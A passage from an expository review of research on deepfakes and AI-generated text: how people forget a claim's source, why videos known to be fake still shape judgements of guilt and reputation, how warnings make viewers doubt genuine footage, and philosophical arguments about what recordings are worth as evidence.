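People can also forget that AI was the source when they used it themselves. The chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues tested for this after about a week. When participants worked with the chatbot, they had to paste its text directly into their answers, so they could hardly have missed its contribution. Fewer than a tenth guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier ideas or solutions.

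Mixed work made it harder to remember who had written the sentence, as well as who had come up with the idea:

| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Named the sentence's origin correctly | Confidence about the idea's origin (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | With AI | 89.2% | 78.9 |
| Participant alone | With AI | 80.0% | 80.3 |
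| With AI | Participant alone | 79.0% | 80.0 |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they had written up an AI's idea themselves, they named its origin correctly only 38% of the time, but their average confidence was 80 out of 100. When they and the AI had shared the work, they were about as confident in wrong answers about an idea's origin as in right ones. When they had worked alone, they were almost 11 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

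This could affect belief because people have less reason to check an idea they think is their own. They may also pass it on without mentioning AI, so others aren't warned that it came from AI. Zindulka and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed the ideas, so their experiment shows confusion about the source but not its effect on belief. Participants switched repeatedly between working with the chatbot and working alone, in sessions that averaged 75 minutes, so they had far more chances to notice AI's involvement than someone watching a ten-second clip.

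### Older audiences

Ageing usually harms source memory more than item memory. Older people may recognise a statement almost as well as younger people do but be less able to say who made it. In Begg's terms, source recollection (R) is lower while familiarity (F) stays much the same, so a discredited claim should regain credibility sooner among older people.

In a 2005 study, Ian Skurnik and colleagues told people that certain consumer claims were false. Repeating that a claim was false helped older adults remember this at first, but three days later it had made them more likely to remember the claim as true. The claim had become more familiar, and they had forgotten the context in which they heard it.

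Memory for some kinds of source information declines more with age than memory for others. Tamara Rahhal, Cynthia May and Lynn Hasher (2002) had a man and a woman read statements aloud, and told listeners that one of the two always lied. Older adults were worse than younger ones at remembering whose voice they had heard, but about as good at remembering whether the statement was true. Older adults may remember what a source implies better than its incidental details. If so, older viewers should remember that the events in a video never happened better than the name of the program that made it.

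How people try to remember also matters. In the eyewitness experiment with a misleading text, asking people where each detail came from removed the text's effect. A relative who asks "Where did you see that?" might therefore help an older viewer who still has information about the source but isn't using it.

Younger people are also susceptible to the illusory truth effect. It appears at ages from 5 to 80, and Ye and colleagues describe it as robust across that range.

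### Delayed tests of synthetic video

The most direct delayed test of deepfakes so far went against the prediction. In *Deepfaking the Past* (*Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026), María Soto-Sanfiel and Gina Junhan Fu gave 332 people in the United States a first-person account by Albert Einstein or Marie Curie, as either text or a deepfake video. People who read the text remembered more and judged the account truer, both immediately and a week later. Perceived truth fell over the week in both groups, but faster for the deepfakes. If people had been forgetting why they distrusted the videos, the gap should have narrowed.

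Participants aged 18 to 29 had the lowest scores for recall and perceived truth. This doesn't contradict the research on ageing, because remembering what Curie said is different from remembering how one came across it.

Other results suggest why the deepfakes did not gain persuasive force. *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, which tested 813 people with the same two scientists, found that readers became more absorbed in the text than viewers did in the video, and that this absorption made the message seem more credible. The videos therefore had less persuasive force to recover. People may also remember synthetic material less well. Across three studies with 198 participants, Atzeni, Santirocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering the Unreal*, found poorer memory for AI-generated faces than for real ones, even though participants could not tell the two apart. A sleeper effect requires people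 to remember the content after they forget its source, which is less likely if they forget the content quickly.

The choice of Einstein and Curie also made a sleeper effect unlikely. Both died long before anyone could make such a video, so a viewer who remembers Einstein telling his life story on screen can work out that the video was fake without remembering any label. Hovland and Weiss wrote in 1951 that no sleeper effect should occur if thinking about the message automatically brings its source to mind. A fake video of a living politician laughing at a question gives the viewer no such reminder. The one-week delay was also shorter than the average of 18 days in the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín combined.

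No researchers in these studies discredited a believable video of a living person after people had watched it, then compared their beliefs weeks later with those of people who had never seen it. The follow-ups by the Cork group and by Guo and colleagues do not fill this gap, because the Cork group had already told everyone the truth and Guo and colleagues showed only the headlines. Research on text and stories therefore gives the prediction qualified support, while the sparse evidence from synthetic video leans against it.

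## Why a video known to be fake still shapes judgement

The synthetic clips discussed so far misled people who never knew or had forgotten where the clips came from. But a viewer can also know that AI generated the clip of the laughing politician, say so when asked, and still think he is callous. Source monitoring may not fully explain this judgement, because the viewer has made no source error. Recognising where a video came from is a separate step from disregarding the video, and people may do the first without the second.

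Continued influence is the effect of information on people's judgement after they learn it is false. Psychologists have two main explanations for it. One is failed retrieval, in which the false content comes to mind easily but the correction takes more effort to recall and may not surface when it is needed. The other is that a correction leaves a gap in a person's understanding of what happened. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) write in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* that this gap is uncomfortable, so people fill it with whatever information they have, accurate or not.

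Suppose a fake video shows a politician admitting that he closed a hospital as a favour to a property developer. One voter learns that the video is fake but doesn't think of that when the closure comes up in conversation. Another remembers that it is fake but has no other explanation for the closure. Reminding the first voter that the video is fake should help, but the second needs a better explanation.

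### A confession nobody made

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the effect of known fakes in three experiments. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video that appeared to be secretly filmed in a bar. In it, John Carter, a fictional local government official, tells someone across the table that he took a bribe. In the transcript in Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, he adds that the police can't prove it and that the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. An actor recorded the scene, and the researchers made the deepfake by swapping another actor's face onto his.

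In Experiment 1, 75 of the 175 participants in the United States read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake" and then watched it. The other 100, the controls, watched the genuine recording with noise from a slot machine covering the incriminating words. Everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, "impossible to say", is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

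Warned viewers averaged 0.87, close to "maybe yes", and controls averaged −0.40. When participants explained their answers, 53.3% of the warned group said they thought Carter was guilty at least partly because of what was in the video, compared with 12% of controls. Only 13.3% of the warned group gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

This was a demanding test because viewers saw the warning first, which is when sleeper-effect research suggests it should work best, and they had no time to forget it.

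Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who accepted that the video was fake. These viewers also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them (53.8%) still judged Carter guilty from the video. The published figures imply that 12 of the other 23 (52%) did the same. In this experiment, accepting that the video was fake made almost no difference to whether people used it.

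The result has two weaknesses. The 52 people were grouped by their answers, so they may differ from the controls in other ways. Clark and Lewandowsky also excluded 29 people who failed an attention check. For the warned group, the check was a question about where the money was hidden, so it may have removed some viewers who stopped listening because they knew the video was fake.

### A warning that lowers guilt without raising suspicion

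Experiment 2 added the comparisons that the first one lacked. Clark and Lewandowsky randomly assigned 275 Americans to the genuine video or the deepfake, with no warning, the specific warning from Experiment 1, or a generic warning that asked them to be aware that deepfakes exist. A seventh group saw the control video. Participants rated how likely the video was to be a deepfake on the same scale as guilt:

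| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty (−3 to 3) | The video is a deepfake (−3 to 3) | Judged him guilty from the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Genuine | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
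| Control | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt ratings 2.43 points above those of the control group. With the specific warning, the difference was 0.91 points, so the warning removed just over three-fifths of the effect. Among the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either warning and accepted that it was fake, 44.7% still judged Carter guilty from the video. Their average rating was 0.43, which was higher than the control group's by an only just significant margin.

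The generic warning cut guilt ratings for the genuine video from 2.18 to 1.49, but it did not reliably change whether people thought the video was fake. If anything, they were slightly less likely to think so. It also lowered guilt ratings for the deepfake about as much as the specific warning did, even though the specific warning convinced far more people that the video was fake. People who saw the generic warning may have kept their opinion of the video but become less willing to condemn someone based on any video, including genuine footage.

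So people's judgements of guilt did not simply follow their judgements of where the video came from. But each group had only 34 to 48 people, and a larger experiment might find that the specific warning does reduce guilt ratings more.

Experiment 3 used generative AI, trained on three minutes of footage of an actor, to make a two-minute video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, apologises to her followers because someone saw her eating a burger. The 223 participants, all in the United Kingdom, rated whether they believed someone had seen her do so. Their ratings averaged 2.00 among those who watched the genuine version without a warning and 1.04 among those who watched the deepfake after a specific warning.

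Accepting the warning seems to have mattered more this time. The 30 people who accepted that the deepfake was fake averaged 0.67, which implies an average of about 1.6 for the 20 who did not. Even so, half of the 30 believed the confession because of the video. There was no control video, so Clark and Lewandowsky could compare these ratings only with the midpoint of the scale and with the genuine version, and could not measure what people would have believed about Palmer after hearing nothing incriminating.

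### Were viewers only judging a story?

Carter and Palmer are fictional, so participants had to imagine a world in which Carter is a real official and a video of him is fake. Some may have ignored the second part and taken the video as showing what happened in the story. They would then be like viewers who call the villain of a thriller guilty, which is not a mistake about evidence, because the events on screen are the events of the story.

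Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people routinely make moral judgements about fictional characters, and that few viewers would call a film villain innocent merely because the film is fiction. They add that participants' explanations dealt with the evidence inside the scenario and its credibility, and that none suggested confusion about the scenario's structure. But they concede that they cannot rule out the objection, so some of the video's apparent influence may come from participants not attending to which parts of the task were supposed to be fake.

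The comparison with films seems to support the objection as much as the reply. It shows that people can take a fictional scenario seriously, but also why they might be right to use a fictional video as evidence about a fictional man. The written explanations are better evidence for Clark and Lewandowsky, though a participant who missed the distinction between the story and the fake video within it would have had no reason to mention that distinction.

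The warnings still reduced guilt ratings considerably, so many participants must have understood that the video was fake within the story. The objection applies mainly to the influence the video still had after the warnings. Experimenters could address it by asking participants what they think is true in the story before asking about guilt, or by using a harmless claim about a real person and debriefing participants afterwards.

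### A fake witness

Spearing and colleagues instead tested a fake video that accuses someone other than the person on screen. The team included Clark and Lewandowsky, so this was not an independent replication, but the samples were much larger and the design was different. Participants first read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run in which a driver seriously injured a woman. It included comments about the state of the road from a fictional local politician, Christian Whittaker. Most participants then watched a podcast clip, under a minute long, in which an AI-generated woman says she saw the crash and recognised Whittaker at the wheel.

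This setup weakens the objection about fiction, because a confession in a film usually settles what happened, whereas a stranger's accusation in a mystery may well be a lie. The objection still has some force, though, because mystery readers also expect a named suspect to matter, and the briefing included no other suspect.

In Experiment 1, Spearing and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people in the United Kingdom to five groups. The control group read only the briefing. The other four groups saw the witness speak with a British or an Indian accent, with or without a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The researchers expected the Indian accent to make her less credible because earlier work had found that listeners trust foreign-accented speakers less.

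All four groups that saw the video thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did, whether or not they had read a warning. Based on the published test statistics, the warning lowered guilt scores by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and it worked about equally well with both accents. Contrary to expectation, the Indian accent made the accusation more credible than the British accent did and raised guilt scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. British participants may have noticed flaws more easily in a synthetic British voice than in one with a less familiar accent.

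The way Spearing and colleagues scored guilt in this experiment could have exaggerated the video's influence. Half the score came from participants' written summaries, which scored −3 if they did not mention Whittaker as the culprit, 0 if they expressed doubt about his involvement and 3 if they blamed him. Someone who wrote that there were unconfirmed claims about a politician therefore scored higher than a control participant who had never heard the claims, even though both had described the evidence fairly. But the results were similar when the researchers used only the rating questions, and Experiment 2 used only rating questions.

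Experiment 2, with another 1,250 people, kept the British accent and added a voiceover that introduced the witness. In one version she was a respected family doctor. In the other she was a publicity-seeking socialite with past convictions for fraud. The differences below are estimated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size:

| Introduction of the witness | Warning | Guilt score above the control group (standard deviations) |
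|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | No | about 2.2 |
| Respected doctor | Yes | about 1.5 |
| Socialite with fraud convictions | No | about 1.3 |
| Socialite with fraud convictions | Yes | about 1.0 |

Even together, a warning and a witness's bad reputation removed only about half of the accusation's effect. The warning had less effect when the witness had a bad reputation, perhaps because participants had already discounted some of what she said.

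The witness's reputation should not matter to anyone who is sure the video is fake, because her honesty has no bearing on an accusation she never made. Yet among warned participants, the difference between the doctor and the fraudster was still about half a standard deviation. Some were probably unsure whether the warning was right, while others may have gone on judging the accuser's character as if she were a real person. Presenting her as more or less credible did not affect whether people thought the video was fake.

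Spearing and colleagues suggest that the gap explanation may account for the influence the video had despite the warning. There had been a crash, somebody had driven away, and Whittaker was the only suspect, so dismissing the video left participants with no driver. This explanation fits the first Carter experiments less well, because people knew of his bribe only from the video. Once they discounted the video, they had no crime left to explain.

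Failed retrieval could still explain the result, even though participants had read the warning only minutes earlier and many of them correctly said that the video was fake. They seem to have answered the questions about guilt first, so the question about fakery could have reminded them of a warning they had not been thinking about when they judged Carter or Whittaker. Hovland and Weiss made a similar distinction in 1951, when students could still name a distrusted source but no longer seemed to connect it with what they had read.

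Changing the order of the questions would help separate the two explanations. If people judge guilt less harshly after saying whether the video is fake, failed retrieval is at least part of the problem. If the order makes no difference but naming another likely driver does, the gap explanation becomes more convincing. Neither team ran these comparisons.

### Thinking less of someone for words they never said

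The experiments on Carter and Whittaker mainly measured what people believed had happened. A fake can also change an attitude, such as how much someone likes or trusts a politician. A viewer may be certain that the politician never laughed about the hospital and still feel a little colder towards him. Weikmann points out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers have paid less attention to how misleading images alter beliefs than to whether people can tell a deepfake from authentic media.

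In the first Carter experiment, warned viewers also rated Carter less suitable for public office than controls did, averaging 1.45 compared with 0.13 on a scale where higher numbers meant less suitable. Anyone who thought Carter took a bribe had a good reason to want him out of office, so this result doesn't clearly show that an attitude can survive without the belief behind it.

The political scientist Emily Thorson compared the attitudes of people who had read misinformation and its correction with those of people who had read neither. According to the review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, she found that misinformation can shape people's attitudes even when they recognise that it is false. She called these lasting effects "belief echoes".

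Deepfakes of real politicians can apparently do the same. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues studied them in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the team ran the experiments in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered three surveys within a week and watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake.

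The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, verbally attacking immigrants. Participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still rated the politicians lower after watching them. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician. Those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma had little room to lower their ratings.

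Viewers' opinions on the issues did not change. Americans who saw the fake Pelosi defend the riot did not become more sympathetic to it. Seeing the video twice lowered their opinion of her further but did not make them find the video more believable, so there was no illusory truth effect.

Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made the deepfake even less believable to them but did not repair the politician's reputation. Advice beforehand on how to spot fabricated news had almost no effect. By the end of the week, most of the damage to the politician's reputation had faded in both countries, whereas a sleeper effect would have made it grow.

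Petrova reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they may be small. Actors provided the voices and the videos had slight visual faults, which probably helped viewers notice that something was wrong. The statements were also very out of character. In a separate experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat were less credible than plausible ones but damaged the politician's standing more. A fake may therefore lower opinion of its subject most when few people believe it, perhaps because more offensive statements also tend to be less plausible.

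Fact-checks can sometimes repair a reputation. In another experiment, with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal harmed an innocent politician's reputation, and a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced or removed the harm. Spearing and colleagues also cite research in which corrections often eliminated the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of someone. They were surprised that their own warning did not do so, and suggest that a single accusation about a specific incident may be harder to correct than the lists of unrelated bad behaviour used in earlier work. That would explain Whittaker's case better than Pelosi's, because the Pelosi deepfake did not involve an unsolved crime.

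Pelosi's ratings may have dropped because hearing her appear to defend rioters made viewers angry, and the anger became attached to her even as they rejected the video. Thinking of her might then feel vaguely unpleasant, without viewers tracing that feeling back to the fake. This would extend source monitoring from memories to feelings. These experiments do not test the explanation, because nobody asked participants where their feelings about the politicians came from.

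### When using a fake is a mistake

Clark and Lewandowsky hold that people should discount a video they know to be fake when they form beliefs about facts, because it has no evidential connection with reality. This is clearly right for a fabricated confession. If AI generated Carter's words, they are no evidence that he took a bribe, however natural he looks saying them.

Many participants were not in that position, because they only suspected that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky counted "maybe yes" as accepting the warning, along with "probably yes" and "definitely yes". Suppose a viewer is evenly balanced about a man's guilt before watching him confess, and afterwards thinks there is a 70% chance that the video is fake. If it is fake, the viewer should stay at 50%. If it is genuine, suppose the confession would make guilt 95% likely. The overall probability of guilt is then:

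0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.635

With these invented numbers, someone who thinks the video is probably fake could reasonably answer "maybe guilty". If the viewer were 95% sure it was fake, the result would be about 52%, and the confession should have almost no influence. Ratings from people who answered "definitely" would therefore be a better test of continued influence than the average for everyone who leaned towards "fake".

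Viewers also have good reason to keep some doubt about warnings, because warnings can be wrong. In Experiment 2, Clark and Lewandowsky told 38 people that the genuine recording was a deepfake, and 65.8% of them still judged Carter guilty from it. Those who rejected that warning were right about the video. Viewers who had read the specific warning thought the deepfake was more likely to be fake than the genuine recording was, so they did not rely on the warning alone. In all three experiments, most people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning and accepted that it was fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual fault.

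A synthetic video can also contain true information, as the educational one about viruses did. Viewers who learn from it are not making a mistake, provided there is a reason besides the video to think the facts are correct.

Satire is a harder case because it can change a viewer's judgement by drawing attention to something true. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes an analysis of a database of political deepfakes, with particular attention to the 2024 American presidential election. Most of them were not meant to mislead. Some mocked politicians through absurd humour, some argued for a cause or taught people about deepfakes, and many tried to make a candidate look better. If a comedian's deepfake shows a politician laughing as he closes a hospital ward, it may remind a viewer that he really did vote to cut the hospital's budget, and the viewer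 may reasonably think less of him for that vote.

The same viewer would be wrong to think less of him because of the laugh. A simple check is whether the viewer could defend the new opinion without mentioning anything that happened only in the fake. People who thought worse of Pelosi because she seemed to excuse the Capitol riot could not have defended their opinion that way.

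## How suspicion spreads to genuine footage

Suppose the politician really did laugh at the question about the hospital closure, and a journalist filmed him. A viewer who has heard that fakes are everywhere may decide that AI made the recording. Source-monitoring research predicts this mistake, because people who cannot tell genuine clips from synthetic ones rely on what they expect. Those who expect many fakes will demand more evidence before accepting any clip as real, so they will reject more genuine recordings as well as more fakes.

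### When suspicion pays

In signal detection terms, discrimination (d′) stays the same while the criterion (c) goes up. A hypothetical viewer at first calls 80% of genuine clips and 60% of fakes real. After some weeks of alarming news about deepfakes, she calls 65% of genuine clips and 42% of fakes real. Her d′ is still about 0.59, but her c has risen from −0.55 to −0.09.

Whether the change helps her depends on how many of the clips she sees are fake. For every 1,000 clips, the results would be:

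| | 10% fake, before | 10% fake, after | 50% fake, before | 50% fake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips she accepts | 720 | 585 | 400 | 325 |
| Fakes she accepts | 60 | 42 | 300 | 210 |
| Clips she judges correctly | 760 | 643 | 600 | 615 |
| Chance that a clip she calls real is genuine | .92 | .93 | .57 | .61 |

If 10% of the clips are fake, her new caution leads her to reject 18 more fakes but also 135 more genuine clips. If half are fake, she rejects 90 more fakes and 75 more genuine clips, so she is right slightly more often than before. Her caution makes her more accurate only when more than about 45% of the clips are fake.

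The bottom row shows when doubt is reasonable. If one clip in ten is fake, a clip that looks real to her is genuine 92% of the time, even before she becomes suspicious. If half are fake, the figure falls to 57%, and it would be sensible for her to suspend judgement when she has no other evidence that a clip is genuine.

This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. An employee who hears the boss's voice asking for an urgent bank transfer has much more to lose by believing a fake than by double-checking a genuine call. With 10% fakes, the extra caution is worthwhile if believing a fake does more than 7.5 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine clip.

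Few people can count the fakes they see, so many probably judge how common fakes are from the news. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow report a rough search of popular American news websites that they ran in March 2021. It returned 11,700 articles, 62.5% of which contained words such as "threat" or "danger". They also note that only 4.1% of a large British sample had already seen a famous deepfake of Barack Obama. People then had probably heard about deepfakes far more often than they had knowingly watched one.

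### What a generic warning does

Ternovski and colleagues tested the effect of general warnings about deepfakes in two experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor, posing as a politician, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a face-swapped deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a general warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. Participants later rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3.

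Without the warning, people could not tell the deepfake from the genuine video. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the genuine video, and these increases did not differ significantly. The warning therefore changed people's criterion for judging a video fake but had no detectable effect on their ability to tell the two videos apart.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched genuine footage of a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The warning raised their ratings by 0.26 points. The researchers did not make a deepfake of Romney, for ethical reasons, so this experiment measured acceptance of genuine footage but not the ability to tell it from fake footage.

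| Video | Warning | Disagreed that it was a deepfake | Neither | Agreed that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the invented politician | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Genuine footage of Romney | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Genuine footage of Romney | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

If "agreed" counts as calling the video fake, the criterion rose by about 0.3 in each case, or two-thirds of the rise in the worked example. Even without a warning, fewer people vouched for the real video of Romney than for the fake video of an invented politician. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, but we would expect this result if people judge by plausibility, since few Republicans say what Romney said and nobody knew what to expect of the invented politician.

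The warning also lowered the share of participants who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points. Participants who lost this belief were worse informed than if they had watched the same footage without a warning.

An alarming message directly above a video is a strong warning, whereas people in everyday life may watch a clip days after reading about deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how quickly the effect fades or whether it builds up with repeated exposure. They also caution that other ways of informing people might not have the same effect. Clark and Lewandowsky, for instance, found that a generic warning made viewers of John Carter's fake confession less sure of his guilt but no more likely to call the video fake. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips on spotting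 flaws did not make people more sceptical of authentic pictures, although earlier training that repeatedly showed people only synthetic images had done so.

### Rejecting real clips without being biased

People can reject a lot of genuine footage without being biased towards answering "fake". In *Synthetic Realities*, participants accepted only 64% of the genuine clips as real. The researchers took this as a sign that people doubt authentic footage once they know AI clips may be present.

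The other results suggest otherwise. Half the clips were synthetic and participants were right 60% of the time overall, so they must have identified about 56% of the synthetic ones. They therefore answered "AI-generated" for about 46% of all clips, slightly below the true share of 50%. Their c was about −0.10, a slight lean towards "real". They rejected genuine clips mainly because they were poor at telling the two kinds apart. Knowing that some clips were AI-generated may have made them more suspicious, but the experiment had no uninformed group for comparison.

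In Wegmann and colleagues' third experiment, people who suspected that an educational video had been altered found it less credible, with a correlation of −.40 across all versions of the video. Suspicion may have lowered credibility, but viewers who found the presenter unconvincing may also have come to suspect alteration as the reason.

### Doubt, cynicism and withdrawal

More suspicion can help or harm a viewer, depending on what it leads to. Someone with healthy doubt withholds judgment on the clip of the laugh, then accepts it when two other journalists who were in the room confirm it. A cynic rejects it no matter who confirms it, because he thinks all footage is equally worthless. Another viewer may stop following the news or forming opinions about it.

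Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes* that knowing something requires believing it, so people who protect themselves from fakes by not forming beliefs also miss out on true ones. He describes the philosopher Sven Bernecker's proposal for "news abstinence", which means following less news and avoiding some sources and topics. People may also withdraw simply because checking takes time. Even someone who is confident that she could verify a clip may decide that it isn't worth an evening.

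In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick predict a spiral in which fakes create uncertainty, which leads to distrust, then cynicism, and then less care over what people share. Their experiment, published in 2020, tested the first two steps. They showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two were short clips that ended with the insult. The full version continued past the insult and revealed that the comedian Jordan Peele was supplying the voice.

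Vaccari and Chadwick then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. About 36% of those who saw a shortened version answered "don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Between 15% and 17% of each group wrongly said yes, with no significant difference between the groups. So hiding the reveal made people more uncertain without deceiving more of them. Some of the uncertainty may have been reasonable, since participants couldn't be sure what Obama had said in private.

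The evidence for the second step is weaker. On a four-step scale, uncertain people trusted news on social media 0.175 points less than others did, after allowing for how much they had trusted it beforehand. Seeing a short cut raised the chance of being uncertain by 8.5 percentage points, so its effect on trust by this route was:

0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015

The rest of the effect was +0.005 and not statistically significant. Overall, watching a short cut lowered trust by only about a hundredth of a point. The researchers could not assign people to be uncertain, so something else may explain why uncertain people were less trusting. Everyone watched a deepfake and nobody judged genuine footage, so the experiment measured uncertainty about one claim and stated trust in social media news, but not discrimination or criterion.

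In later experiments, Michael Hameleers and colleagues, who made the deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, measured different outcomes. In the three experiments listed in Ching and colleagues' review, they measured how credible people found the message, what people thought of the politician and whether people agreed with the politician on the issue. None of these measures shows whether watching a deepfake makes people doubt the next genuine video.

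### Suspicion outside the laboratory

In late 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had not appeared in public since a stroke months earlier, released a video that some of his opponents decided was a deepfake. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reports that soldiers attempted a coup a week later and gave the video as part of their reason. Forensic analysts never found any manipulation, and Bongo later reappeared. Many Gabonese already suspected the government of hiding something, so the idea of deepfakes probably gave existing distrust a new form.

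Officials can make the same mistake. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of fabricating a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Video forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* examined tweets about deepfakes during the Russian invasion of Ukraine. According to Ching and colleagues, the most common deepfake-related misinformation in those tweets was real media that people had labelled as deepfakes. This shows that some users publicly call genuine footage fake. It doesn't show how common the suspicion is, because the sample contained only tweets that mentioned deepfakes, and people who believed the genuine footage they watched had no reason to mention them.

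One way to test whether suspicion is spreading to genuine footage would be to ask the same people every year how common they think fakes are, and have them judge a fresh mix of genuine and synthetic clips. If suspicion were spreading, their estimates would rise and they would accept fewer genuine clips, even in years when their ability to tell the two apart stayed the same. Surveys of trust in news would not be enough on their own, because researchers were already reporting a worldwide fall in trust in 2018, when few people had seen a deepfake, and a further fall could have many causes.

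An alarming warning can make people doubt the genuine video beneath it, at least for a few minutes. These studies did not show that warnings make people generally cynical, so that they reject footage whatever the evidence or watch less news. Withdrawal from the news would be especially easy to miss, because researchers ask participants to watch the clip, and people who have given up on the news may not sign up.

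### How much information a video carries

Philosophers disagree about how much the public would lose if fakes became common. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. Harris explains this with Fallis's comparison to snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. The pattern is a reliable sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but it is less reliable where both live, even when the snake a predator meets is a coral snake.

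The same reasoning applies to a video as to vivid detail in a memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convincing video of the laugh would appear with probability 10% if the politician had laughed. If he hadn't, the probability was 0.1% before AI generators existed and is 2% now. The video used to be 100 times as likely to appear if he had laughed as if he hadn't, and now it is only 5 times as likely. A viewer who initially thought there was a 10% chance he had laughed should once have become 92% sure after seeing the video, but should now become only 36% sure.

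The video in this example is still evidence, because it more than triples the probability that he laughed, but it can no longer persuade a sceptical viewer by itself. The journalist's genuine recording also becomes less convincing, although it is just as accurate as before, because the viewer has to allow for the possibility that it is fake.

Harris goes further and argues that fakes need not exist to threaten knowledge. Where fakes are likely to exist, a viewer may be right about a genuine video only by luck. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* makes a similar argument about sophisticated fakes that are still rare. The title refers to a puzzle about a driver who looks at the one real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. He correctly thinks it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he would have thought the same of the painted fronts.

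This standard for knowledge is stricter than most people need. When one clip in ten is fake, the hypothetical viewer is right about 92% of the clips that look real to her. A philosopher might say she doesn't know what happened in any of them, but she would still do well to act on most of them. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) draws on research into animal signals to make a related reply to Fallis. It argues that deepfakes may well increase the chance of being fooled, but the threat to knowledge could still be negligible.

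### Recordings as a check on what people say

Recordings provide information about single events. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that they also keep people honest when reporting what they saw or did. She calls this role an epistemic backstop.

Sometimes a recording corrects a false report. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated his denials in good faith. In 1974 he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned against him, and he resigned within weeks.

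More often, in Rini's view, the mere possibility of a recording makes people speak more carefully about public events. When Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers thought the possibility of tapes made Comey more credible. Comey knew that Nixon had bugged the Oval Office, so he had good reason to give an account that a tape would not contradict.

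Rini thinks that a series of public disputes over whether recordings are fake could destroy this role, whichever side turned out to be right in each. She explains why by comparing photographs with paintings. A painting of a Sicilian temple she had once visited looked wrong to her, and a photograph later showed that the painter had moved the temple to improve the view. A painting, like a verbal report, depends on its maker's honesty, whereas we treat a photograph more like seeing the place for ourselves. If recordings come to depend on their makers' honesty too, they can no longer settle a dispute between two people who each claim to be honest.

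People have been able to edit photographs for well over a century without any such collapse. Rini replies to this objection that moving pictures with sound seem more real to us than photographs do, so losing confidence in them would be more disturbing. She adds that a second recording used to be strong support for the first, but fakers can now generate a matching one when challenged.

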